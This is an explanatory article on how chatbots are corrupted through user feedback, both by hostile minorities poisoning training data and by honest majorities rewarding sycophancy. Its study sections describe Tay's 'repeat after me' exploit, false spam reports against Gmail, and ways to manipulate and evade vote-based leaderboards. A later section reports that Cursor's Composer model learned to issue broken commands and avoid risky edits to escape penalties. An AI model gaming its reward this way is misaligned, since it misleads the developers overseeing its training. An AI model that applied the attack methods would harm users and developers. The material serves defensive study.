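# Hostile Minorities and Honest Majorities: Two Ways User Feedback Corrupts Chatbots

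## How does a chatbot learn from its users, and what can corrupt the lesson?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds conversations in ordinary language. The well-known ones now run on large language models, which are neural networks. A developer first trains the network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then trains it further until its answers are useful. Users contribute to that second stage, often without knowing it. They rate answers, choose between two drafts, complain, rephrase questions, and return the next day or don't. Any of these actions that a developer turns into training data is a feedback signal.

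Such signals can corrupt a chatbot in two ways. A small number of users can supply bad lessons on purpose, as happened to Microsoft's Tay in 2016. Planting bad examples or ratings in training data is called poisoning. Many ordinary users, with no wish to mislead anyone, can also reward answers that please them. That tends to produce sycophancy, meaning the chatbot tells people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. The best-known case is an update to ChatGPT in April 2025.

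### Three routes from user to model

The crudest way for a chatbot to learn from its users is to imitate what they type, sometimes within the same conversation. According to *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a report on a chatbot that Meta opened to the American public, this makes sense in small talk, where both sides play similar roles and a person's lines can serve directly as examples of what the bot should say. It does not suit an assistant, because someone who asks for a recipe does not want the bot to ask for one in return. The report also cites Tay as a reminder that some users will be adversaries.

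A chatbot can also learn from a user without being trained, because the text already in a conversation shapes what the model writes next. BlenderBot 3 also saved short notes, such as "I have a black cat", to a long-term memory for use in later replies. Elon Musk blamed this kind of influence when Grok, his company xAI's chatbot, praised Hitler on X in July 2025. In a post that CBS News quoted, Musk wrote that Grok "was too compliant to user prompts". Such influence does not change the model itself unless the developer later trains on the text.

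The second route is this later training, in which the developer stores conversations, selects from them, and trains a new version. BlenderBot 3 worked this way. The paper's full title includes the word "continually", but Shuster and colleagues added a footnote to it explaining that training would happen in successive large batches and that the live model would not change while people talked to it. Collecting first and training later, or batching, gives a developer time to look at the data.

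Chat logs don't record which answers were good, so developers have to infer this, most obviously from the user's next message. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 real conversations turn by turn and found that feedback made up more than half of what users wrote in the later turns. Most of it was negative, with users correcting the model, complaining or rewording the same request. Praise was rare and didn't always mark a good answer. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly drawn prompts, and when the researchers read them, they found users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Automatic classification was also unreliable, as GPT-4o-mini correctly labelled 55% of turns as praise, complaint or neither in the fully labelled conversations.

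It is still unclear whether such material helps in training. Liu and colleagues used the content of users' complaints to write better answers, then trained models on those answers. This helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports better results with WildChat, one of the two chat collections Liu and colleagues had used. Its method compares the model's original answer with what the model would have written if it had already seen the user's follow-up. The resulting models followed instructions better without getting worse at other things. The logs therefore contain useful information, but its value for training depends a good deal on how a developer extracts it.

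User feedback can also reach a model without passing through the developer's logs. People publish the machine-written text they like and discard the rest, and the published text becomes part of the next model's training data. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) likens this to training on a hidden reward, which is hard to control because nobody wrote it down.

The third route is approval, which matters most for flattery. Users signal it when they click thumbs up or thumbs down, choose between two answers side by side, or return to the chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns among the measures in its A/B tests, in which a small group of users tries a new version and the company compares their reactions with other users'. These results help the company decide which version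 to release. A company can also train the model directly on thumbs ratings, as OpenAI did for its April 2025 update.

### How preference training works

To train a chatbot on approval, a developer has to turn opinions into numbers. The standard procedure starts with the model writing two or more answers to the same prompt and a person judging which is best. That person may be a reviewer working for the developer, as in Anthropic's plain-language description of its training, or a user clicking on one of two drafts.

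Next the developer fits a reward model, a second network that reads an answer and returns a single number, its score. The fitting follows the Bradley-Terry rule, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to rank things from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point means raters should prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means 88%. To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts it until its predictions match the choices people made. If 60% of raters pick A, the best-fitting lead for A is about 0.4 points. If 90% pick A, it is about 2.2.

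The next step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The developer also applies a penalty that grows as the chatbot moves away from the starting model. The penalty is needed because the reward model has learned only from answers like those the starting model wrote, so its scores for very different text are unreliable.

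Training methods vary. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight given to each affects how the chatbot behaves. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

The formula has no term for truth. If most raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, the wrong answer gets the higher score, and the fit is still statistically good.

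### Noise, falsehood and shared bias

Random noise does the least damage. Raters get tired, misread the question or hit the wrong button. Suppose that 80% of people prefer answer A, and that one vote in ten is recorded for the wrong answer. A then receives 74% of the recorded votes. It still leads, and collecting more votes makes its lead clearer. A developer who knows the error rate can also correct for the noise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that subtracts the expected effect of the flipped votes, and puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%. The correction fails at an error rate of 50%, because the votes then carry no information.

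Experiments support this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some of the labels in a training set with random ones, then tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark where the task is to pick the better of two answers and guessing scores about 0.5. The score was 0.843 with clean labels, 0.804 with a quarter of the labels random, 0.757 with half and 0.722 with three quarters. It fell close to the guessing level, to 0.532, only when every label was random. With half the labels random, the score on safety questions fell only from 0.897 to 0.878, but the score on reasoning fell from 0.804 to 0.619.

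Deliberately false votes differ from random noise because saboteurs can choose which votes to falsify. They can also agree with others to falsify the same ones and vote honestly on everything else, so that the errors are concentrated on one topic or one kind of request. A correction that assumes the same error rate everywhere will not account for this.

Shared bias is an error that most raters make in the same direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives two examples: longer answers look more helpful, and people prefer a fluent wrong answer. Collecting more votes measures this bias more precisely but doesn't remove it. If 60% of users pick the fluent wrong answer, a hundred votes will estimate that share to within about five percentage points (one standard error), and ten thousand will estimate it to within half a point.

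*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that raters who pass attention checks and answer consistently on clear-cut items still give inconsistent judgements elsewhere, so carelessness is not the whole explanation. The inconsistencies vary systematically with the framing of the prompt and the type of content. The paper grants that a richer statistical model, with separate parameters for each rater, could in principle account for these patterns. However, such parameters help less when nearly everyone leans the same way than when raters differ from one another.

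Users can also disagree without any of them being wrong. The same answer can seem thorough to one user and long-winded to another, and the caution that people want from a chatbot on medical questions can be tiresome in small talk.

### How many users, and what they intend

Bad feedback can come from a few users or from many, and either group may or may not mean harm, which gives four cases.

| | No wish to mislead | Intent to mislead |
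|---|---|---|
| **Few users** | Honest minority: people with an unusual taste, or a mistake that few others make | Hostile minority: a group, often coordinated, that rewards abuse or falsehood |
| **Most users** | Honest majority: ordinary users who like answers that agree with them | Hostile majority: saboteurs who cast most of the votes |

The honest minority seldom does much damage because other users outvote it, but it is sometimes right. In the data, an engineer who marks down a fluent but mistaken answer about bridge loads looks much like a user who marks down a correct one. Hostile users can form a majority on a single subject, even though it is hard to imagine them doing so across a service with hundreds of millions of users. An obscure question may attract thirty ratings in a month, so forty hostile accounts could be a majority.

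The two failures also interact, because hostile users need fewer votes to overturn a result when honest raters only narrowly favour the better answer. Suppose that a share p of honest raters choose the better of two answers, and that hostile users, who always choose the worse one, cast a share h of all votes. The better answer keeps its majority as long as (1 − h) × p is more than one half. When 90% of honest raters favour the better answer, hostile users need about 44% of the votes to overturn the result. When 60% favour it they need 17%, and when 52% do they need only 4%. Below 50%, the worse answer wins without any hostile votes. These thresholds are only a guide, because they treat each pair of answers in isolation, whereas a real reward model also carries over what it learned from other pairs.

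Users' intent can be hard to classify. The users who praised a model for answering requests it should have refused may have had bad purposes, but many presumably liked the answer and said so, which makes their feedback an honest report of what they wanted.

### What developers collect, and how often they retrain

The European Union now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training content, and the form includes questions about user data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists feedback that users send through thumbs and feedback buttons, chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, and some use of internal models by the company's staff. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that when a user clicks a thumb, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years and separates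 it from the user's ID before using it. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) mentions chats with its Gemini apps and human-preference data. In OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company answered "no" for user data from the new model itself and "yes" for user data from its other products, including ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex.

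Whether a company trains on users' data by default depends on the type of customer. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT learns from individuals' conversations unless they opt out, and from business customers' data only if they opt in. GitHub adopted a similar rule for its coding assistant Copilot on 24 April 2026, and now trains on what individual subscribers type, which suggestions they accept or modify, and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. None of the training summaries gives user feedback's share of the total training data.

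Companies have mostly retrained their chatbots at intervals of months. OpenAI counted five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in the year to May 2025. In March 2026, *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) still described the dominant approach as offline, meaning that models learn nothing from their use after release. This may be changing. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) states that the company trains on interactions with Grok and that the model is "continuously refined on new data" after the June 2026 cut-off, but it gives no schedule and does not specify whether the new data includes conversations.

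The clearest exception is Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Musk's SpaceXAI has since bought it and trained Grok 4.5 alongside it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The model learns from whether users accept or reject its suggestions. In a simplified example, it receives a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user doesn't, and zero for making no suggestion, so it does best by suggesting an edit only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Releasing a version and gathering data for the next step took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

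Cursor releases a new version of its larger coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training the model on signals such as whether its edits survive in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. In A/B tests, edit survival rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. The team still works in batches, because the signal is so noisy that progress shows only over large amounts of data, and it runs automatic tests before each release.

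Some of Composer's bad lessons came from the way Cursor scored its work, not from bad user feedback. The team at first discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The team found this second problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward.

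## What went wrong with Tay, and what was changed afterwards?

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft launched on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. It wrote in the style of a 19-year-old American girl, for an audience aged 18 to 24. Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets later because some of those tweets were racist, sexist or antisemitic. Users certainly got Tay to publish vile things, but it is much less certain that they taught it anything, even though people have cited it ever since as the chatbot that its users corrupted.

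### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft promoted Tay as a bot that improved with use. On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it, and that it would record conversations to tailor its speech to particular people. This tailoring affects one user at a time. A hostile minority can corrupt a chatbot for everyone only if its messages change the replies that other people get, and Microsoft never published enough about Tay to show whether Tay worked that way.

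Microsoft had taken some precautions. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), its engineers trained Tay on anonymised public data and on material by professional comedians. They also gave it prepared answers on some sensitive subjects. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) gives the example of Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after a police officer put him in a chokehold. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, later wrote that the company had also installed "a lot of filtering" and run user studies and stress tests.

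The most detailed timeline of the attack comes from Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog by Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science. Users of /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan, opened their first thread about Tay at 11am on launch day. For almost six hours they baited the bot more or less at random. This amused them but, in Thomas's judgement, did not corrupt Tay. At about 4:50pm a Twitter user discovered by chance that Tay would obey the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later somebody posted instructions on /pol/.

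*Repeat After Me* (flyingpenguin, 2016) describes how users got Tay to post offensive text. A user typed the command "repeat after me", Tay agreed, the user typed the text, and Tay posted it word for word under its own name. The user could then circulate a screenshot of that post alone, which made the words look like Tay's own.

Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst tweets, one of which called for genocide, according to The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016). Staff may also have intervened in Tay's replies about Gamergate, an online campaign that harassed women in the video game industry. When users tried to get Tay to support the campaign, it at one point replied "i think i do", but it later answered questions about Gamergate with one of a couple of almost identical condemnations. The Post read these as a sign that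 Tay's team was correcting it, while Thomas read them as a rule against trolling. Shortly after midnight, Tay tweeted "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx" and then stopped tweeting.

Microsoft's explanation shifted over the next two days. In a statement on 24 March, the company said that as Tay "learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", and that these reflected how some people were talking to it. On 25 March Lee published an apology, which *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported the same day. Lee blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. He admitted to a "critical oversight for this specific attack" but did not say what Microsoft had overlooked. The first statement suggests that Tay had learned bad behaviour from users, but Lee's wording could equally describe an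 ordinary security flaw.

### Parroting or learning?

The repeat command is the best-documented part of the story. *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (The Verge, 2016) reports, from a search through Tay's tweets, that many of the nastiest copied what a user had dictated. The flyingpenguin post goes further, reporting that among tens of thousands of tweets, the objectionable ones were "almost always" dictated. It concludes that people exploited a feature and that learning had nothing to do with it. However, its author shared only a small, non-random sample, so nobody else can check the proportion.

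If this is right, nobody poisoned Tay, because a bot can repeat a sentence on command without learning anything. However, ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American research organisation MITRE, lists Tay as a case of poisoning. According to the copy of the entry on PromptRiskDB, Tay used its Twitter conversations as training data, and the attackers used the repeat command to skew that data. For this to be true, Tay must have stored and reused the dictated sentences. Thomas at first believed that it had, and wrote that the phrases were turning up again in Tay's later conversations. He withdrew the claim after looking for examples and finding none.

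In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas also tried to trace the command to ALICE, a free chatbot program whose replies follow hand-written rules. A set of ALICE rules from 2001 includes entries for "repeat after me" and "repeat this", and Thomas inferred that Microsoft had used ALICE or something like it and had forgotten to remove these entries. But when he tried the phrases on a public version of ALICE, only "repeat this" worked. "Repeat after me", the phrase that had worked on Tay, produced just an ellipsis. Thomas had no access to Tay's code, and Microsoft has not confirmed his theory. An anonymous commenter on his blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay, called it a search engine with no AI in it, but this is also unverified.

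Users did not dictate all of Tay's offensive replies. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas found the thread in Google's cache and confirmed that nobody had used the command to dictate the reply. IEEE Spectrum presents it as proof that Tay had internalised the trolls' language. Thomas thought it more likely that Tay had assembled a garbled sentence from a large body of older text, linking Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism and then connecting them to Gervais. He suggested that Tay might have credited Jesus in the same way if the user had asked whether Gervais was a Christian.

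A third possibility is that the problem was in the data Tay learned from before launch. *TayAndYou*, a post on Smerity.com, argues that the bot was "toxic before human contact" and that many of its most notorious replies were near-copies of old text. The post shows one reply that duplicates a message from a month earlier, so the trolls of 23 March cannot have been its source. Because that reply was witty rather than offensive, it shows that Tay copied old text but does not establish that the abuse came from there. The post also suggests that Tay may not have learned at all after launch, but acknowledges that outsiders could only speculate about the model.

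Tay also contradicted itself. The Verge reported that within 15 hours it called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and also tweeted "i love feminism now". It praised the transgender celebrity Caitlyn Jenner as a hero and elsewhere denied that she was a woman, and nobody had dictated either remark. If trolls had been steadily retraining Tay, its replies should have moved in their direction. The mixture is easier to explain if Tay was drawing on a mixed stock of text or following the cue of whoever was talking to it. It doesn't rule out learning, since Tay was also hearing from plenty of friendly users.

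There is therefore good evidence that people exploited a feature to produce many of the worst tweets, but it is unproven that this explains the whole incident. To show that Tay learned from the attack, someone would need to find phrases that hostile users fed it and that it later used, unprompted, with other people. Thomas found none, which is some evidence against learning, but Microsoft was deleting tweets throughout the day, and only the company had the full logs. The best evidence for learning is Microsoft's own description of the product, which it wrote partly as advertising.

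Hostile users can corrupt a bot that does learn as it goes. Thomas quotes a developer on the forum Hacker News whose chatbot became "casually racist" a day or two after it went live. The developer used the logs to trace this to one vitriolic person, and left the bot running to see what would happen. Some months later it had picked up more words from other people and was much less racist, though it still lapsed occasionally. This is only an anecdote, but the developer had the bot's logs, and nobody outside Microsoft had Tay's.

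### Should Microsoft have expected it?

On its first day, Tay insulted Zoe Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of Gamergate. Quinn responded that anyone designing a product in 2016 should ask how people could use it to hurt someone.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, turned this complaint into a longer argument about what they call learning software, meaning any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. Developers of ordinary software release a fixed program, and when it fails, somebody can usually trace the failure to the code. Developers of learning software can't know in advance how it will behave, so they should plan for unwelcome behaviour even if they can't predict its form. The three had been warning about such systems since 2008, and in 2011 wrote that they preferred artificial agents to be "boringly predictable".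 They took Lee's list of filters and tests as a sign that Microsoft knew harm was possible.

They also criticised Microsoft's supervision of the bot. Microsoft took Tay down only after the damage was done, and they couldn't tell whether the company was reacting to the tweets or to the public outcry. They argued that close human monitoring in the first 24 hours would have kept all of the abuse from the public and left the attackers unsure whether they were succeeding. This would have required someone to approve each tweet before it went out. Tay averaged about 100 tweets a minute. At five seconds per tweet, nine people reading at once could have kept up with that average, though replies would have been slower, with long queues at busy times. A company of Microsoft's size could have afforded this.

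Miller and colleagues would have gone further and tested Tay on volunteers first, with controls on what they could say to it. They doubted that a university ethics board would have approved the experiment as Microsoft ran it. They did not require a chatbot to fully understand every remark before release, a standard MIT Technology Review (2016) called "a risky 20-year research project rather than a product".

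Much of their case assumes that Tay learned from the public. If most of the harm came from users dictating Tay's words, Microsoft made a more ordinary mistake. Thomas blamed poor quality control, saying that somebody should have found the command that allowed this and removed it before launch. If anything, this makes the company look worse, because testers can look for a command that is already in the program but can't examine habits that a bot has yet to acquire.

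### After the shutdown

Lee promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent. Within a week, Tay was back online, because Microsoft, by its own account, had inadvertently activated it during testing. Fortune (2016) reported that on 30 March the bot got stuck in a loop with itself and several other accounts, tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second and filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft made the account private and never relaunched Tay.

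In December 2016 Microsoft released a successor, Zo, with much tighter limits on what it would discuss. According to IEEE Spectrum, the company designed Zo to shut down conversations about politics, religion and other contentious subjects. If a user persisted, Zo left with a line such as "im better than u bye". Such limits can work whether or not a bot learns from its users, because they act on the conversation itself, but they also turn away people with innocent questions about religion. The limits did not always work, since Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was violent. Zo remained on social networks until 2019.

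Microsoft had done better with XiaoIce, a similar chatbot that it launched in China in 2014. Fortune put XiaoIce's audience on the social network Weibo at 15 million, and Lee said Microsoft had hoped to repeat this success with Tay. Some of the press called XiaoIce the "nicer" or "kinder" of the two, according to an essay from Santa Clara University. New America points out that XiaoIce operated where free speech is more restricted. The two bots also differed in language, platform and users, so it is hard to draw a technical lesson from comparing them. XiaoIce's good record may also have misled Microsoft, because it gave the company little experience of the kind of attack that Tay met on Twitter.

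None of this repaired Tay. If the command was the whole problem, Microsoft could have fixed it by deleting the command. If Tay had learned from the trolls, Microsoft would have had to discard what it had learned and check new data before using it. Microsoft never published an account of doing either, so outsiders can't say whether a second Tay would have lasted a day on Twitter.

Later developers have mostly avoided letting chatbots learn from live conversation without review. Meta, which cited Tay in its BlenderBot 3 report, trained in batches. Cursor releases new versions every few hours but tests each one first. xAI has not published enough about Grok 4.5 to show whether it is an exception.

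Checks before training would not have stopped the "repeat after me" trick, though, because it did not require changing the model. Neither did the prompts that Musk blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler.

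## How do batching and filtering protect training from hostile users?

Batching gives the developer time to limit how much any one user contributes, discard suspicious data, and test the new model while the old one stays in service, though it removes no bad data by itself. The delay also makes an attack harder to refine. Tay's attackers saw at once which tricks worked, whereas people who submit false votes to a batch may wait weeks for the next model, and even then can't easily tell which votes had any effect.

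Spam filters also learn from users, and they faced this problem before chatbots did. When people mark an email as spam or not spam, Gmail can use their reports to train its filter. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview that draws on Google's anti-abuse work, describes spammers who reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" so that the filter would learn to let such emails through. Gmail faced at least four large attempts of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

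Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data a small group can supply, comparing each new filter with the previous one, and keeping a "golden dataset" that a new filter must classify correctly before launch. The overview is good evidence of the threat and of how an experienced team responded, but it doesn't report how far any of the four attempts shifted the filter, so it doesn't show how much each defence contributed.

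### Limiting each user's share

Suppose 100,000 honest users give three ratings each, while 50 hostile accounts give 10,000 each. The hostile accounts then supply 62.5% of the data. If the developer counts at most 20 ratings per account, their share falls to 0.3%. A gentler version of the cap gives each additional rating from the same user less weight.

Caps on how much data each user contributes may improve the data even when nobody is attacking. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, trained one model on conversations from 1,268 people and another on the same amount of data from ten heavy users. The model trained on the larger group did better on a test built from real users' requests.

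A cap works only if the developer can tell users apart. In the example above, the hostile group could regain its old share by opening 25,000 accounts. Bursztein reports that such limits have fed a busy black market in accounts and internet addresses, so an attacker who can afford enough of them can get around the cap.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) works out the expense for Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank chatbots, but they have the same form as the votes in preference training. If an attacker needs N actions and the site allows m per account, the cost is:

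(N/m, rounded up) × price of an account + N × price of an action + preparation

Requiring a login makes accounts more expensive, and lowering m forces an attacker to buy more of them. Puzzles that are hard for automated programs make each action more expensive. These measures also burden honest visitors. One simple option in the paper is to set m at the median number of queries per user, which would restrict roughly half of users.

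The paper also tests whether a user's votes look honest. The site calculates how likely an ordinary voter would be to produce the same sequence of votes, then compares that probability with those of many simulated honest sequences. It flags the user if fewer than 1% of the simulated sequences are as unusual as the user's. A service with a million honest users would flag about 10,000 of them by mistake, so a flag is a reason to ignore someone's votes but hardly to ban them.

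This test caught attackers who promoted their favourite chatbot and voted at random on everything else. It missed attackers who followed the site's public ranking when their favourite wasn't involved, because their other votes looked normal. The researchers' answer was to publish a slightly falsified ranking, so that anyone who copied it would stand out. More falsification made attackers easier to catch but the ranking less useful. The researchers concede that a rich enough attacker could hire many people to vote normally most of the time, and that stopping this would be almost impossible.

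### Testing the new model before release

Some false data will get past any cap, so the developer also needs to examine what the model has learned. One method is a dark launch, in which the old and new models process the same live traffic but users see only the old model's output. The developer can also run both models on past data, or run an A/B test. The comparison is simple for a spam filter, since each email either changes category or doesn't. Two versions of a chatbot will word almost every answer differently, so the developer must first decide which differences matter.

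A large change in a model's behaviour is a reason to investigate, but a good update also changes behaviour. To tell whether the update made the model worse, the developer needs a trusted reference set of examples whose correct labels are known independently of the users being checked. Hostile users cannot alter these labels, however many votes they cast. If the new model gets too many of the examples wrong, the developer keeps the old model and looks for the cause.

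The main weakness of a reference set is its coverage. Suppose it has 1,000 questions, and five of them concern the subject of an attack. A model that has learned the wrong answer to all five loses half a percentage point overall, which could easily pass for ordinary variation. Breaking the results down by subject would help, but only if the developer has thought of the right subjects.

Waiting longer gives more time for checks, but it also makes the feedback less useful. Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor keeps its training cycle to about five hours partly so that the feedback is about the version of the model being trained. Feedback on an older version makes training harder and raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Five hours is enough for automatic tests, but it leaves people little time to read the data.

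### Scoring the users

A developer can also try to identify users who give false feedback and remove that feedback before training. Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta studied this for BlenderBot 3 in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). They built a test called SafetyMix, in which a classifier learns from users' labels whether a message is safe or offensive. The classifier had 128 million parameters, far fewer than a current chatbot has, and it wrote no text. The results are still useful because the study compared several defences against several kinds of hostile user under the same conditions.

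Ju and colleagues started with 30,000 messages whose correct labels they knew. Half were ordinary, and half came from people whom earlier researchers had asked to write messages that would be hard for a classifier to label. Ju and colleagues divided the messages among simulated users, about ten each. Half of the users were "helpers", who labelled everything correctly, and half were "trolls". In the main experiment, trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all labels were false.

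Each run used only 200 messages for training and 24 for tuning, and tested the classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, of which 900 were safe. The error rates weight safe and unsafe messages equally, so a classifier that called everything safe would have a 50% error rate, the same as guessing.

To find false labels without knowing the correct ones, the researchers used cross-validation, which checks each part of the data against the rest:

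1. Divide the training data into several parts.
2. Set one part aside and train a classifier on the others.
3. Use that classifier to predict the labels in the part set aside.
4. Repeat this for every part, and mark each label that disagrees with the prediction as suspicious.

Setting part of the data aside matters because a classifier can memorise the labels it trains on, including false ones. The simplest defence is to remove every suspicious example and train a final classifier on the rest.

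This method treats each message separately, although somebody who gives one false label on purpose will probably give more. The researchers therefore also looked at each user's record. One defence discarded everything from users whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often. Another discarded everything from the worst users and then removed suspicious examples from everyone else.

A softer version gives each example a trust score:

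score = α × trust in this example + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other examples

Trust in an example is the probability that the cross-validation classifier assigns to the user's label. Each example's score is a weighted average of its own trust and the average trust in the user's other examples. The developer chooses α, the weight on the example itself, and removes examples that score below some threshold, so the same label can be kept from one user and removed from another. Suppose that α and the threshold are both 0.5 and the classifier gives a label a 60% chance of being right. If the user's other labels average 90%, the score is 0.75 and the example stays. If they average 20%, the score is 0.40 and the developer removes it.

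The table gives the final classifier's error rates in the main settings.

| Defence | Helpers only | Trolls flip 80% of labels | Trolls mark everything safe | Trolls label mostly at random | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% | 16% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious examples | 5% | 19% | 20% | 8% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 13% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
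| Soft trust score | 4% | 15% | 17% | 9% | 30% |
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

Against trolls who flipped labels, the combined filter cut the error from 31% to 12%. Removing all the trolls' data, which was possible only because the researchers knew who the trolls were, cut it to 8%. The error did not return to 4% because there was less data left to learn from. Discarding whole users worked less well than discarding single examples, because these trolls gave correct labels a fifth of the time and the filter discarded those too.

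The combined filter caught 83% of the troll examples, but only 54% of what it removed was troll data. Losing legitimate data matters more with 200 training messages than it would for a service with millions of ratings. When there were no trolls, the filter raised the error only slightly, from 4% to 5%.

Ju and colleagues found that error rose steadily with the share of false labels and reached about 50%, no better than guessing, once half the labels were false. The test was severe because few services will have hostile users making up half of the total, but it was also easy in one respect, since the simulated trolls followed fixed habits and did not try to build a good record before lying.

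### The trolls that the filters missed

The researchers' "gaslight trolls" supplied only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise, such as insults without swear words, and marked them all as safe. Training with no defence had an error of 21%. No method did better, though one that blended users' labels with the classifier's own predictions matched it. Filters based on users' records did worse, with errors of 28% to 38%. Removing exactly the right examples would have brought the error down to 5%.

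Cross-validation checks whether a label fits the rest of the data. In this experiment, the helpers wrote ordinary messages, so the rest of the data contained no correctly labeled subtle insults to contradict the trolls, who agreed with one another. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is part of the problem, along with the imbalance that comes from marking everything safe.

Filtering also removed honest users' examples. The soft trust score found only 7% of the gaslight trolls' examples, and 78% of what it removed came from helpers. If the helpers' messages resembled the original collection, in which one in ten was unsafe, the training set held only about ten correctly labelled unsafe examples, and losing even a few would hurt training. But the loss of helpers' examples doesn't explain every result. The filter that discarded whole users had the highest error of all, even though it caught 63%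 of the gaslight examples and removed nothing from helpers.

A trusted reference set that included subtle insults would reveal the classifier's mistakes on them before release, but not which users caused those mistakes. To identify those users, the developer would have to add some correctly labelled insults to the training data, so that cross-validation could check the trolls' labels against them.

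### Filtering BlenderBot 3's real users

Ju and colleagues also tried their approach on conversations between members of the public and BlenderBot 3. Paid workers judged 31% of the human messages poor, and 42% of those rude or inappropriate. Three workers then labelled each of 527 messages from 81 conversations, and the researchers took the majority verdict as correct.

The users had not labelled their own messages, so cross-validation had no labels to check. The researchers instead ran an existing safety classifier on each message. Combining a message's score with the scores of the same user's other messages identified bad messages better than using each score alone. This result supports the main finding of SafetyMix, though the sample was small. The experiment also tested only whether the filter could detect bad messages, not whether it could detect false ratings or whether a chatbot trained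 on the filtered data would improve.

Because of these results, Shuster and colleagues planned to filter BlenderBot 3's future training data by user. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) later reported in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that around 30% of BlenderBot 3 participants had sent toxic messages or held adversarial conversations, according to an automatic classifier. The team took 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, removed users whose reactions disagreed too often with cross-validation, and trained a reward model on the rest.

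The filter raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on just 22,928 labels from paid workers reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered reactions to those labels brought it to 89.2%. The comparison somewhat favours the paid workers' labels, since the test answers also came from paid workers. Even so, the filter's gain of 1.3 percentage points is modest compared with the result in SafetyMix, where discarding suspicious users cut the error by eight points when trolls flipped labels.

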